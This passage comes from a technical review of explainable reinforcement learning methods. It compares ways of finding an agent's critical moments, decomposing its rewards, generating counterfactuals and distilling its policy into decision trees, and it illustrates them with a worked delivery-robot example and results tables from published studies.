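The gap to the worst action measures how bad a mistake could be, and the gap to the second-best shows how clear the choice was. But Amir and Amir acknowledge that the gap to the worst action is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Suppose the robot could also drive down the stairs, which is worth −50 in every state. It would never do so, but the gap would become 60 with a high battery and a clear corridor, and only 54 with a low battery and a person ahead. The most important state would become the least important, because the gap would now rank the states by how well things were going.

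Jacq and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The gap to the worst action mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure. The gap to the second-best action was about the same all along the best route. Only the gap to the average random action singled out the key, the doors and the treasure.

These gaps also depend on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. If the robot valued Go at 3 instead of −12 with a low battery and a person ahead, the gap would fall from 16 to 4. A summary would then probably leave out the state in which the robot came closest to a serious mistake. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes the clips with the largest gaps as representative of the agent's best performance, and adds other criteria for choosing moments.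 To learn an agent's weaknesses, a reviewer would also need to see situations where it rates all its options about equally.

### Where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. *I Don't Think So* points out that two good agents often have the most at stake in the same states and act the same way there, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. For example, a second robot might act like the first, except that it sets off when the battery is low and nobody is ahead. Both summaries would probably start with the same scene, in which the robot charges because its battery is low and a person is in the way.

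Amitai and Amir's solution, the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, lets one agent lead and computes at each step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the algorithm lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the leader's path. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up. For the two robots, this would produce a scene with a low battery and a clear corridor, in which one robot charges and the other drives off.

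Two agents may disagree far too often for anyone to watch every case, and many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place a few seconds later, even if each rated the other's choice as poor. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead:

Importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the last states the two agents reach. V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 before summing.

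A disagreement has high importance when both agents' estimates favour the same end state, so the measure can miss disagreements about goals. Suppose a fast car and a cautious car each value their own end state at 1 and the other's at 0. The two values for each state then add up to 1, so the disagreement has an importance of 0. Yet Amitai and Amir give the choice between faster and safer cars as a reason for comparing agents.

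### Predicting the return from recordings

EDGE, by Guo and colleagues, works without Q-values and needs only recordings of the states, actions and rewards. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes a sequence one step at a time, first converts each step of an episode into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of how quantities vary together, then uses the similarities between steps and between episodes to give each step a single value f. Finally, a linear regression predicts the episode's final reward y from these values:

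y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

A step with a large weight w has a large influence on the prediction, so EDGE treats it as important.

The weights are attached to positions in the episode, such as the tenth step, rather than to situations, so they work best when episodes follow a similar schedule. The robot might meet a person on the second step of one run and the tenth step of another, and a single set of weights can't suit both. Guo and colleagues describe a variant that computes separate weights for each episode.

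*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues) presents a method for agents in security applications. According to the survey by Cheng and colleagues, it trains a neural network on recorded runs to estimate how much each state in a run contributed to the final reward. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs even less information because it learns from videos of episodes without a record of the actions. It is trained to predict the return, and then masks frames to find those on which the prediction depends.

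A moment can predict the outcome even if the agent's choice at that moment didn't matter. Suppose the robot needs a lift, and the lift breaks down. The breakdown strongly predicts a low return, so a model trained on recordings may mark it as critical. But the Q-value gap at that moment would be close to zero, because nothing the robot can do will deliver the parcel. In one Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the paddle misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was caught out of position, but if so, the mistake must have come earlier.

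Recordings also show only what the agent did. The robot always charges when its battery is low, so no recording shows it driving on towards a person instead. From these recordings, a model could learn that the return is lower with a low battery and a person ahead (4) than with a high battery and a clear corridor (10), but not that the worst action in the first state would lower the return by 16 points.

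### Replacing the agent's actions

Researchers can find out whether a choice mattered by changing it. Jacq and colleagues build this into the agent's training. They give the agent one extra action, the lazy action, which leaves the step to the default policy. Every time the agent chooses an action itself, it pays a penalty η. It therefore learns to take control only when

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) under the default policy > η

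With a random default policy, the left side is the last column of the robot's table. At a penalty of 3, the robot would take control only when a person is ahead, and at a penalty of 5, only when the battery is also low. These thresholds are approximate because later penalties and random actions would change the Q-values.

In the Atari game Breakout, an agent trained in this way took control just before it had to hit the ball, and in Bowling only while it was preparing to throw. In Gravitar, such agents scored almost as much as an ordinary agent while controlling fewer than 10% of the steps. So in some games, a small share of the decisions accounts for most of the score.

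This approach trains a new agent, and the states where that agent takes control may not be the critical ones for an agent already in use. The results also depend on the default policy. If the robot's default were to wait, taking control would gain 4 points when the battery is low, and 2 points when the battery is high and the corridor is clear. It would gain nothing when the battery is high and a person is ahead, because waiting is already the best choice there. That state ranks last in importance with this default, although it ranked second with a random one.

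StateMask explains an existing agent and doesn't need its Q-values. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network, the mask, which at each step either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. They train the mask by reinforcement learning to keep the expected total reward, R, as close as possible to the original:

minimise |R(agent with mask) − R(original agent)|

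A mask that never replaced an action would achieve a perfect result, so the full objective also requires it to replace some of them. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action there unchanged.

If the mask had to replace half the actions in the robot's delivery run, it would replace those at the start and end, when the battery is high and the corridor is clear, because a different action there loses only 3 points on average. The average loss is 6.5 points when the person appears and 10 when the robot turns back. These losses are 1.5 times those in the table because the replacement is never the action the robot would have taken.

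The mask can also account for combined effects across steps, which a gap computed for a single step leaves out. A Pong agent can safely move at random for a few steps while the ball is flying away, but it will probably miss if it keeps doing so until the ball comes back. However, total reward can hide effects that cancel out. If the agent is imperfect, a random action sometimes does better than the agent's own choice. The mask could then replace one harmful action and one helpful action, leave the total reward unchanged, and give both states low importance. *StateMask* lists this as a limitation.

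### Testing an explanation with random actions

The usual form of the removal test for these methods comes from Guo and colleagues. They rank the steps of a recorded episode by importance, take the top few, and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They then replay the recorded actions up to that stretch, act at random until it ends, and let the agent finish the game. In the version that StateMask uses, the score is

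fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. The second term corrects for length, because a long stretch of random actions is likely to do damage anywhere. If random actions during a tenth of the episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. If a stretch half as long does the same damage, the score rises to 2.3.

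The test uses only the longest stretch, so it leaves out critical steps elsewhere in the episode. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches in future.

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on 500 episodes in each of ten games. In every game, it had a higher fidelity score than EDGE and two measures based on value estimates. Randomising the actions at steps the mask rated as unimportant changed the average reward by 5.2% across the ten games, ranging from 0% in CartPole to 15% in the card game DouDizhu. These low figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the mask randomised, since a mask that replaced nothing would score 0%. In five of the games, including CartPole, the researchers set the training bonus for replacing actions to zero.

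The results for critical steps are more informative. For each method, the researchers randomised the 10% of steps that it ranked highest and recorded the fall in the agent's winning rate, in percentage points:

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Loss from a random action | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 85 | 63 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Breakthrough (board game) | 89 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| Connect 4 | 35 | 33 | 23 | 26 |
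| Kick-And-Defend (penalty shoot-out) | 28 | 10 | 28 | 25 |
| StarCraft II | 83 | 70 | 72 | 77 |

StateMask's advantage is very large in Breakthrough, small in Connect 4 and absent in Kick-And-Defend. The experiment had no comparison with steps chosen at random, so it's unclear how much of each fall in winning rate depended on which steps were randomised. In StarCraft II, randomising 30% of the steps reduced the winning rate by 97 points whichever method had chosen them.

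The last column provides little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS, although *StateMask* cites HIGHLIGHTS as a source for that measure. The measure ranks states by their value, whereas HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the gap in value between actions. The robot's most valuable state has a high battery charge and a clear corridor, where a random action does the least harm. The test also suits StateMask well, because the mask is trained to find steps where random actions do little harm, and the test replaces actions at random. Independent tests would help, since Xinyu Xing co-authored EDGE, AIRS, StateMask and the survey by Cheng and colleagues.

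Knowledge of an agent's critical moments can also help an attacker, who may need to interfere with only a few steps.

### Retraining from critical moments

Developers can use critical moments to give an agent extra practice. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games up to the critical steps, tried random actions there, and recorded the states and winning actions in a table. When the agent later reached a recorded state, it took the action from the table. This raised the winning rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games. When Cheng and colleagues tried the same procedure in two of those games, EDGE's explanations produced no improvement. They did better by resuming the agent's training from the start of the critical stretch, which raised the winning rate by 0.5 to 2.5 points in six games.

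However, practising only from critical states can make an agent worse, because it may overfit, adapting to those states and doing less well elsewhere. A robot that always started with a low battery and a person ahead would get little practice at setting off. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting some practice runs at a critical state and the rest at the normal starting point. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RICE worked best when a quarter or a half of the runs started at a critical state, and did poorly when all or none did.

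The researchers also ran RICE with randomly chosen states from the agent's runs in place of the critical ones. The table gives the average reward in five of their eight tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Before retraining | From critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
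| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 3,559 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 2,024 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |

Retraining from critical states alone made the driving and network defence agents worse, while RICE improved them. For driving, random states were much less effective than critical ones, which is good evidence that the explanation identified useful states for retraining. For the two simulated robots, the choice of states made a difference of less than 1%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure.

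RICE also uses a simpler mask than StateMask. Cheng and colleagues assume that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, so they can train the mask to maximise reward, with a bonus for every action it replaces. This reduced the mask's training time by about 17%, with fidelity scores similar to StateMask's. But in the StateMask experiments, a version trained only to maximise reward gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents. Those agents most need retraining, so developers should first check the simpler mask's fidelity on their own agent.

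The procedure requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. It also helps little if the agent has rarely reached good states, because the critical moments in its runs then don't help it find better ones. A state can also be critical even though the agent already acts correctly there. The robot's decision to turn back was the most critical in its run, but it was correct, so further practice there would achieve little. A developer looking for mistakes therefore has to check what the agent did at each critical moment.

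*MAGIC-MASK*, a later extension of StateMask, applies masks to groups of agents that share information about masked states. It is designed to use less computation than StateMask, explore more, and adapt to settings with several agents.

### What critical moments leave out

Most of these methods define importance by reward alone. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) presents HXP, which lets the user define it by another outcome. The user could then find the step that mattered most for keeping the robot away from people, which may differ from the step that mattered most for delivering the parcel. HXP examines what could have happened if the agent had acted differently at each step, so it requires a known model of how the environment responds to actions.

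The viewer still has to work out what the selected moments have in common. Suppose a summary of the robot shows only the two scenes with the largest gaps. In both, a person is ahead. The robot waits in the scene where its battery is high, and turns back to charge in the scene where its battery is low. A viewer might conclude that the robot returns to charge only when someone blocks its way. The scene that would correct this, with a low battery and an empty corridor, is left out because its gap is one of the smallest. *StateMask* acknowledges that showing people the important states may not be ideal, and proposes converting them into strategies that people can understand.

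State-level explanations also don't show why a moment mattered. In a StarCraft II game, StateMask gave high importance to the first few steps, when the agent produced workers and buildings, and low importance to the final attack. The researchers explain that the agent had already destroyed the enemy's army and its units attack automatically, so it would have won even if it had done nothing. This is convincing, but it relies on their knowledge of the game, and someone who had never played StarCraft would see only that the final attack had a low score.

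Jacq and colleagues say that their method does not answer "why" questions. HIGHLIGHTS has the same limitation, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* addresses it by combining HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition.

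## What explains why the agent chose one action over another?

When the robot first met a person, it waited. Someone who asks "why didn't it just go?" wants to know what would have happened if it had gone. Feature scores would show only that the person mattered to this choice, and the 11-point gap between the best and worst actions would show only that a mistake there would have been serious.

Several methods compare the consequences of actions. They split the expected return into parts, replay or simulate the future, trace chains of cause and effect, or alter the situation until the agent acts differently. These methods don't fit neatly into the three levels. A split Q-value doesn't identify a feature or a moment, and it explains one decision rather than the whole policy, so it fits best in the separate reward category that Qing and colleagues proposed. Gozlan and Goldman list causal models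 at the state level, although such a model describes how the environment works. Methods that alter the situation change the input, as feature-level methods do, but they show a whole scene instead of scoring its parts.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

A Q-value adds up everything the agent expects, good and bad. Reward decomposition keeps the types of reward apart. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each type its own Q-value, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

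Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose the robot earns points for deliveries and loses points for collisions and for running flat in the corridor. With a person ahead, its Q-values might split like this:

| Battery | Action | Delivery | Collision | Flat battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Go | 10 | −14 | 0 | −4 |
| High | Wait | 8 | −1 | 0 | 7 |
| High | Charge | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
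| Low | Go | 6 | −14 | −4 | −12 |
| Low | Wait | 5 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Low | Charge | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The explanation for an action depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. With a high battery, the agent waits rather than going because waiting saves 13 points in collisions, which outweighs the 2 points it loses by delivering the parcel later. It waits rather than charging because the parcel arrives sooner, which is worth 2 points, and the collision risk is the same.

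When the battery is low, charging scores higher than waiting only because it avoids a flat battery. If charging itself earned points, those points would appear in a separate column.

Some agents have many types of reward (one that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten), and a full list of differences is then hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to what they call a minimal sufficient explanation. Let Δ be the advantage of the chosen action over the alternative for one type of reward, and d the total of its disadvantages. They look for the smallest set of advantages that satisfies

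sum of Δ over the set > d

If several sets of the same size qualify, they take the one with the largest sum. They then add the few disadvantages that show why the chosen action needs every advantage in the set.

When the robot turns back to charge instead of going, it gives up 1 point for delivery but avoids losing 13 points to collisions and 4 to a flat battery. The minimal explanation keeps only the collisions, since 13 outweighs 1. This is enough to prove that charging is better, but a reader could easily take it for the only reason. Avoiding a flat battery would also have been enough by itself to justify charging, and the robot charges even when the corridor is empty.

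### Why the parts can be wrong

The agent has to learn the separate Q-values, and they are useful only if they describe what it will really do. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each type c after every step as follows:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward of that type, and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* in the next state. Each part therefore learns how much reward of its type to expect if the agent follows its actual policy. The parts provably converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

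An older algorithm, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), learns each part's Q-values as if the agent will next take the best action for that part alone. In a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. The separate Q-values showed that the gold part gave extra value to any action that avoided taking the treasure, because taking it would end the episode and the agent was expected to fetch the gold next. The treasure part's values were still based on the agent taking the treasure next. Because the grid was small, Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the true values, and they found large errors in HRA's parts and almost none in those of their own method.

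The agents in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* learned with HRA. Participants saw bars showing the numbers that the agents added up to choose an action. The bars were therefore faithful to how the agents chose, but they were not necessarily good forecasts of the rewards that the agents would collect.

Wrong values can still help a developer find problems in training. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA had learned large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. They would probably have missed this error if they had seen only a single total. They traced it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

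They also found that agents trained with better methods chose actions almost entirely for shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine listed speed and distance from the pad. The agents landed safely, so this was not a fault in itself, but it showed the developers that the agents were mostly pursuing the shaping rewards rather than the real objective.

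An agent's reward settings alone don't show what it prioritizes. In Pacman, a normal pill earns 1 point and a blue ghost at least 20, yet *Integrating Policy Summaries* reports that an agent trained on these rewards focused on the pills because the maze contains so many.

Reward decomposition requires designers to build it into the training, and the reward has to split into parts that the audience understands. A passer-by would understand "collision" but might not understand "penalty for an unstable angle". *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method beyond agents that choose actions by Q-values to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy together with an estimate of its value.

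### What the agent expects to happen next

Splitting rewards by type doesn't show when they will arrive. A Dataset Similarity Explanation shows the likely future by finding the agent's past observation most like the present one and playing a video of what the agent did next. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du et al., 2025) found that people identified an agent's goal more often from such videos than from three other kinds of explanation. But the videos leave out actions that the agent never takes. Two situations can also look alike but differ in a way that matters, such as the battery level.

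Temporal reward decomposition splits the Q-value by time step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate it with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much the same. The expected rewards at each step do not:

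| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down because the coins come sooner.

To produce such a list, the network needs a larger output that predicts each of the next N rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards. The reward expected three steps from now should equal the reward expected two steps from the next state, after discounting, so the network can learn each prediction from the neighbouring one. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps, but the timing is then less exact.

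Towers and colleagues added this to existing Atari agents by retraining them, and their average scores rose slightly in all three games. In Breakout, for example, the average went from 387 to 399. The scores show that the method does little harm to performance, but also that the retrained agents aren't exact copies, so their explanations may not hold for the originals.

The predictions can show whether a choice matters in the long run. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner, but after that the two forecasts were the same. The agent would probably fire a moment later anyway. The forecasts show when a reward is due but not what it is for, so Towers and colleagues suggest combining them with a breakdown of rewards by type.

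Gozlan and Goldman's method, SPOT, simulates the future instead of predicting it with the agent's network. It samples actions from the agent's policy, counts how often each one comes up, and simulates the state that each leads to. It repeats this from every new state to a fixed depth, producing a tree whose thickest branches show what the agent will probably do. If an agent has Q-values instead of action probabilities, SPOT converts them into probabilities with the same exponential formula that SARFA uses.

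In their traffic-signal case study, Gozlan and Goldman sampled 100 actions at each point and looked three decisions ahead, or about 15 seconds. They compared the most likely path with the path that starts from the second most common action. The method counts trends in queues, rewards and other quantities along each path as votes, then uses the total to advise a human operator to trust the agent, watch it, or intervene.

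They then stopped a car in one lane for ten minutes, beyond the reach of the sensors, so the agent could not detect the queue behind it. Shortly after the car stopped, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and switch to another signal phase, although the sensor readings looked normal. SHAP scores for the same decision showed only which readings the agent had used. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT advised trusting the agent.

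This is weak evidence that SPOT would help in practice. It comes from one scenario and two selected decisions, and Gozlan and Goldman did not measure whether following the advice would have shortened the waiting times. They leave user studies to future work. The test was also easier than a real accident, because the simulator that produced the futures contained the stopped car. A city's simulator would not include a car that the sensors had missed.

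SPOT can also leave out the alternative that people ask about. When the robot waits for the person, its Q-values convert to probabilities of 88% for Wait, 12% for Charge and about 1 in 68,000 for Go. A tree built from 100 draws would almost certainly have no branch for Go, so it could explain why the robot didn't charge but not why it didn't go.

### Chains of cause and effect

People expect an explanation to cover how an action leads to rewards, as well as which rewards are at stake. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) build such explanations from an action influence model, a diagram whose arrows show how quantities in the environment affect one another. A label on each arrow gives the action that causes the effect. Their example is an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and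 nine quantities. To explain why the agent builds a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the goal. Depots make a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings.

One method answers "why not" questions by comparing the chains of effects that lead from each action to the goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) answers the example question "why not build barracks?" by explaining that having more supply depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This is not very satisfying, because the same diagram shows that barracks also lead to a larger army and the same goal. A useful answer would also include how many depots and barracks the agent already has.

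The method learns the strength of the effects from data, but a person must draw the arrows of the causal graph in advance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes this step by learning the arrows as well. It still requires the environment to be described as a set of separate quantities, which a camera image does not provide.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that a model of the environment shows why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. An agent might build depots out of a habit from early training, and the diagram would still show a sensible reason for building them. The paper's remedy is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent, and to mention only quantities that appear both in the tree's decision path for the action and in the causal chain.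 This ties the explanation to the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through the tree's imitation of it.

The same work also includes in its explanations the later action that the present one makes possible. In 240 explanations of StarCraft agents that its researchers had collected from 30 people, future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the game. Many of these explanations had the form "A enables B, and B causes C". For the robot, charging enables it to set off again, which leads to the delivery. A neural network trained on the agent's past actions predicts the middle step, B.

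Alabdulkarim, Riedl and colleagues produce experiential explanations by training models called influence predictors alongside the agent. These models learn how different sources of reward affect the agent in different states, so the explanation can draw on what shaped the policy without a causal diagram.

### Changing the situation until the action changes

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the present situation in which the agent would act differently. The robot waits when its battery charge is high and a person is ahead. If we remove the person, it goes, and if we lower the battery charge instead, it charges. For an agent that works from images, a program has to produce the altered image.

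Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat this as a kind of image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort recorded game screens by the action that the agent chose, and train a generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real screens from generated ones and to guess the agent's action. The generator's training has three aims:

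- the altered screen should look real to the discriminator
- the discriminator should assign it to the desired action
- translating it back should restore the original screen

The last aim discourages unnecessary changes, but nothing guarantees that the change is the smallest possible. In one example, Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill. In the altered screen, a ghost is gone and the agent heads straight for the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost and had not overlooked the path.

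The generator learns from the discriminator's guess rather than from the agent itself, and the guess is often wrong. When Huber and colleagues gave the altered screens to the agents, three Pacman agents chose the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, and two Space Invaders agents did so in 53% and 70%. With an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, the rate was 17% to 28%. The rate also depends on the quality of the recordings. When duplicates were left in and the actions were not balanced, it fell from 59% to 45% for one Pacman agent.

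For a user study, the researchers trained the three Pacman agents to pursue different goals: eating blue ghosts, eating power pills, or staying alive. Participants saw five important moments for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group saw only these moments. Two other groups could also move a slider that turned each screen into its counterfactual, which the new method generated for one group and Olson's method for the other. All participants then selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and got a point for each agent they had understood.

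| | No counterfactuals | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The new method's advantage over no counterfactuals was clear (p = 0.001), and its advantage over the older method was less clear (p = 0.038). Each group started with 30 people, but the final groups were not quite comparable. One reason for excluding people was that they hadn't looked at any of the counterfactuals, which could remove careless participants only from the groups that had them and may have raised those groups' averages. However, the earlier tests suggest that about half of the new method's images would not have led the agent to take the action written above them, so more accurate images might help more.

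Participants also chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to this task. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game, because people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but in Pacman an aggressive agent can earn more points from blue ghosts. Participants were no more satisfied with counterfactuals than without them, and some complained about visual errors in the images.

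Because of such errors, a generated screen may show a situation that could never occur in the game. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that unrealistic counterfactuals waste people's effort and undermine their trust. They also argue that researchers can't just reuse the definition from classifiers, where a counterfactual shows a rejected loan applicant which details to change. An agent's action depends on its goals and plans as well as on what it observes. For example, an altered picture of the corridor couldn't show that the robot would have driven on towards the person if deliveries had been worth more than 6.5 times as much and its later behaviour had stayed the same.

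## What does a model-level explanation tell, and when does it mislead?

A model-level explanation covers all of an agent's decisions at once, while the methods that compare actions explain one decision at a time. The robot's one-sentence rule comes directly from its Q-table. A neural network has no such table to read, so when one controls the agent, researchers train a simpler model to copy the network, study the network's internal activity, or have a language model describe recordings of what the agent does.

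### Copying an agent into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. Each question is a node, and so is each final action, which is called a leaf. The robot's exact tree has two questions and three leaves. If the battery is low, the action is Charge. If not, the action is Wait when a person is ahead and Go otherwise.

The obvious way to copy a network into a tree is to fit the tree to recordings of what the network does, but the tree will make some mistakes, and these can take the agent into states that the recordings don't cover. DAgger, an older imitation method, deals with this by letting the copy control the agent and recording what the network would have done in each state the copy reaches.

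Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added the cost of mistakes to this method. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
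3. Draw a training sample from the data, in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

VIPER finally keeps the tree that performs best in tests. The weight w is the same gap HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important moments, so states where a wrong action could do great harm appear more often in the training sample. If the agent has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the agent's action probabilities instead.

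Suppose the robot's tree may ask only one question. The best question is whether the battery is low, because charging is then always right. For a high battery, the tree has to choose a single action for two different states:

| Tree | Agreement with the robot | Its mistake | Cost of the mistake | VIPER's weight for that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Charge; high: Go | 3 of 4 states | Goes when a person is ahead | 11 | 11 |
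| Low: Charge; high: Wait | 3 of 4 states | Waits when the corridor is clear | 2 | 4 |

Both trees agree with the robot equally often, but one drives into people. If the two states are equally common in the data, VIPER chooses Wait, because the state with a person has the larger weight. The weight for a clear corridor is 4 rather than 2 because VIPER calculates it assuming the worst possible action.

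The safer tree also has a serious fault, because a robot controlled by it would wait until its battery ran low, charge, and wait again, without ever delivering anything. Waiting loses only 2 points if the robot waits once and then goes. The tree's runs would also add many clear-corridor states to VIPER's data, and once these were more than 2.75 times as common as high-battery states with a person ahead, the next tree would choose Go. No single-question tree is good enough here, although 75% agreement might sound acceptable.

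Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can mislead even more than this. In their example, an agent walks along a row of squares. The network walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the turn but earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

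In the Atari game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. VIPER scored 20 with only 127 nodes, so the last point required a tree six times as large. These trees use seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, whereas the network they copy uses the screen image. The trees therefore can't show how the network finds the ball.

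A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in tests. They then used a theorem prover to check every possible starting position. The prover found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Being able to find and repair such faults is useful if the tree is going to play the game, but anyone who had used the original tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the tree's fault to the network.

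### How large the trees get and how much they lose

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table gives the average reward in six of their ten tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
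| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees lost little or no reward in the simpler tasks but about half of it in the two hardest, which involve controlling simulated bodies with several joints. In LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network. That is useful if the tree will replace the network, but it also means the tree doesn't accurately describe how the network behaves.

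A larger tree can recover much of the loss. In HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% of the reward with a tree of 9,757 nodes, nearly five times as many as in a tree with 1,024 leaves. The results aren't directly comparable because they copied a different, weaker network. Both trees are too large for a person to read in full.

Ringer and Tokic therefore prune their trees. Their best method removes the nodes the agent visits least, runs the agent again, and undoes the cut if the average reward falls too far. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward. Pruned trees earned 62% with 126 leaves and 78% with 32, so reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. Rewards also varied widely from run to run.

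This check limits only the drop in average return, so it may miss a rare disaster. Suppose the robot's average return is 10 and the developer accepts a drop of 5%, or 0.5 points. Removing the question about people lowers the return by 11 points each time the robot drives into someone. If the robot meets a person in fewer than about one run in 22, the average falls by less than 0.5 and the pruned tree passes.

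Some practical tasks need only small trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (the 2025 heat-pump study) tests trees with 3 to 31 questions. With enough questions, trees grown step by step, with some branches longer than others, came closer to the network's reward than full trees with the same number of questions. Other researchers make trees more flexible by letting each question combine all the inputs in a weighted sum. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a tree of this kind that played a Mario game but still did worse than the network it copied. Making the tree deeper raised the reward but lengthened the explanation of each action.

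The number of leaves may not be the best measure of how readable a policy is, since a person working out one action follows only one path. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of networks as trees, linear formulas and very small networks, among other forms. They wrote policies out as plain Python code, then used the time to compute an action to estimate the effort of working out one decision, and the size of the code to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

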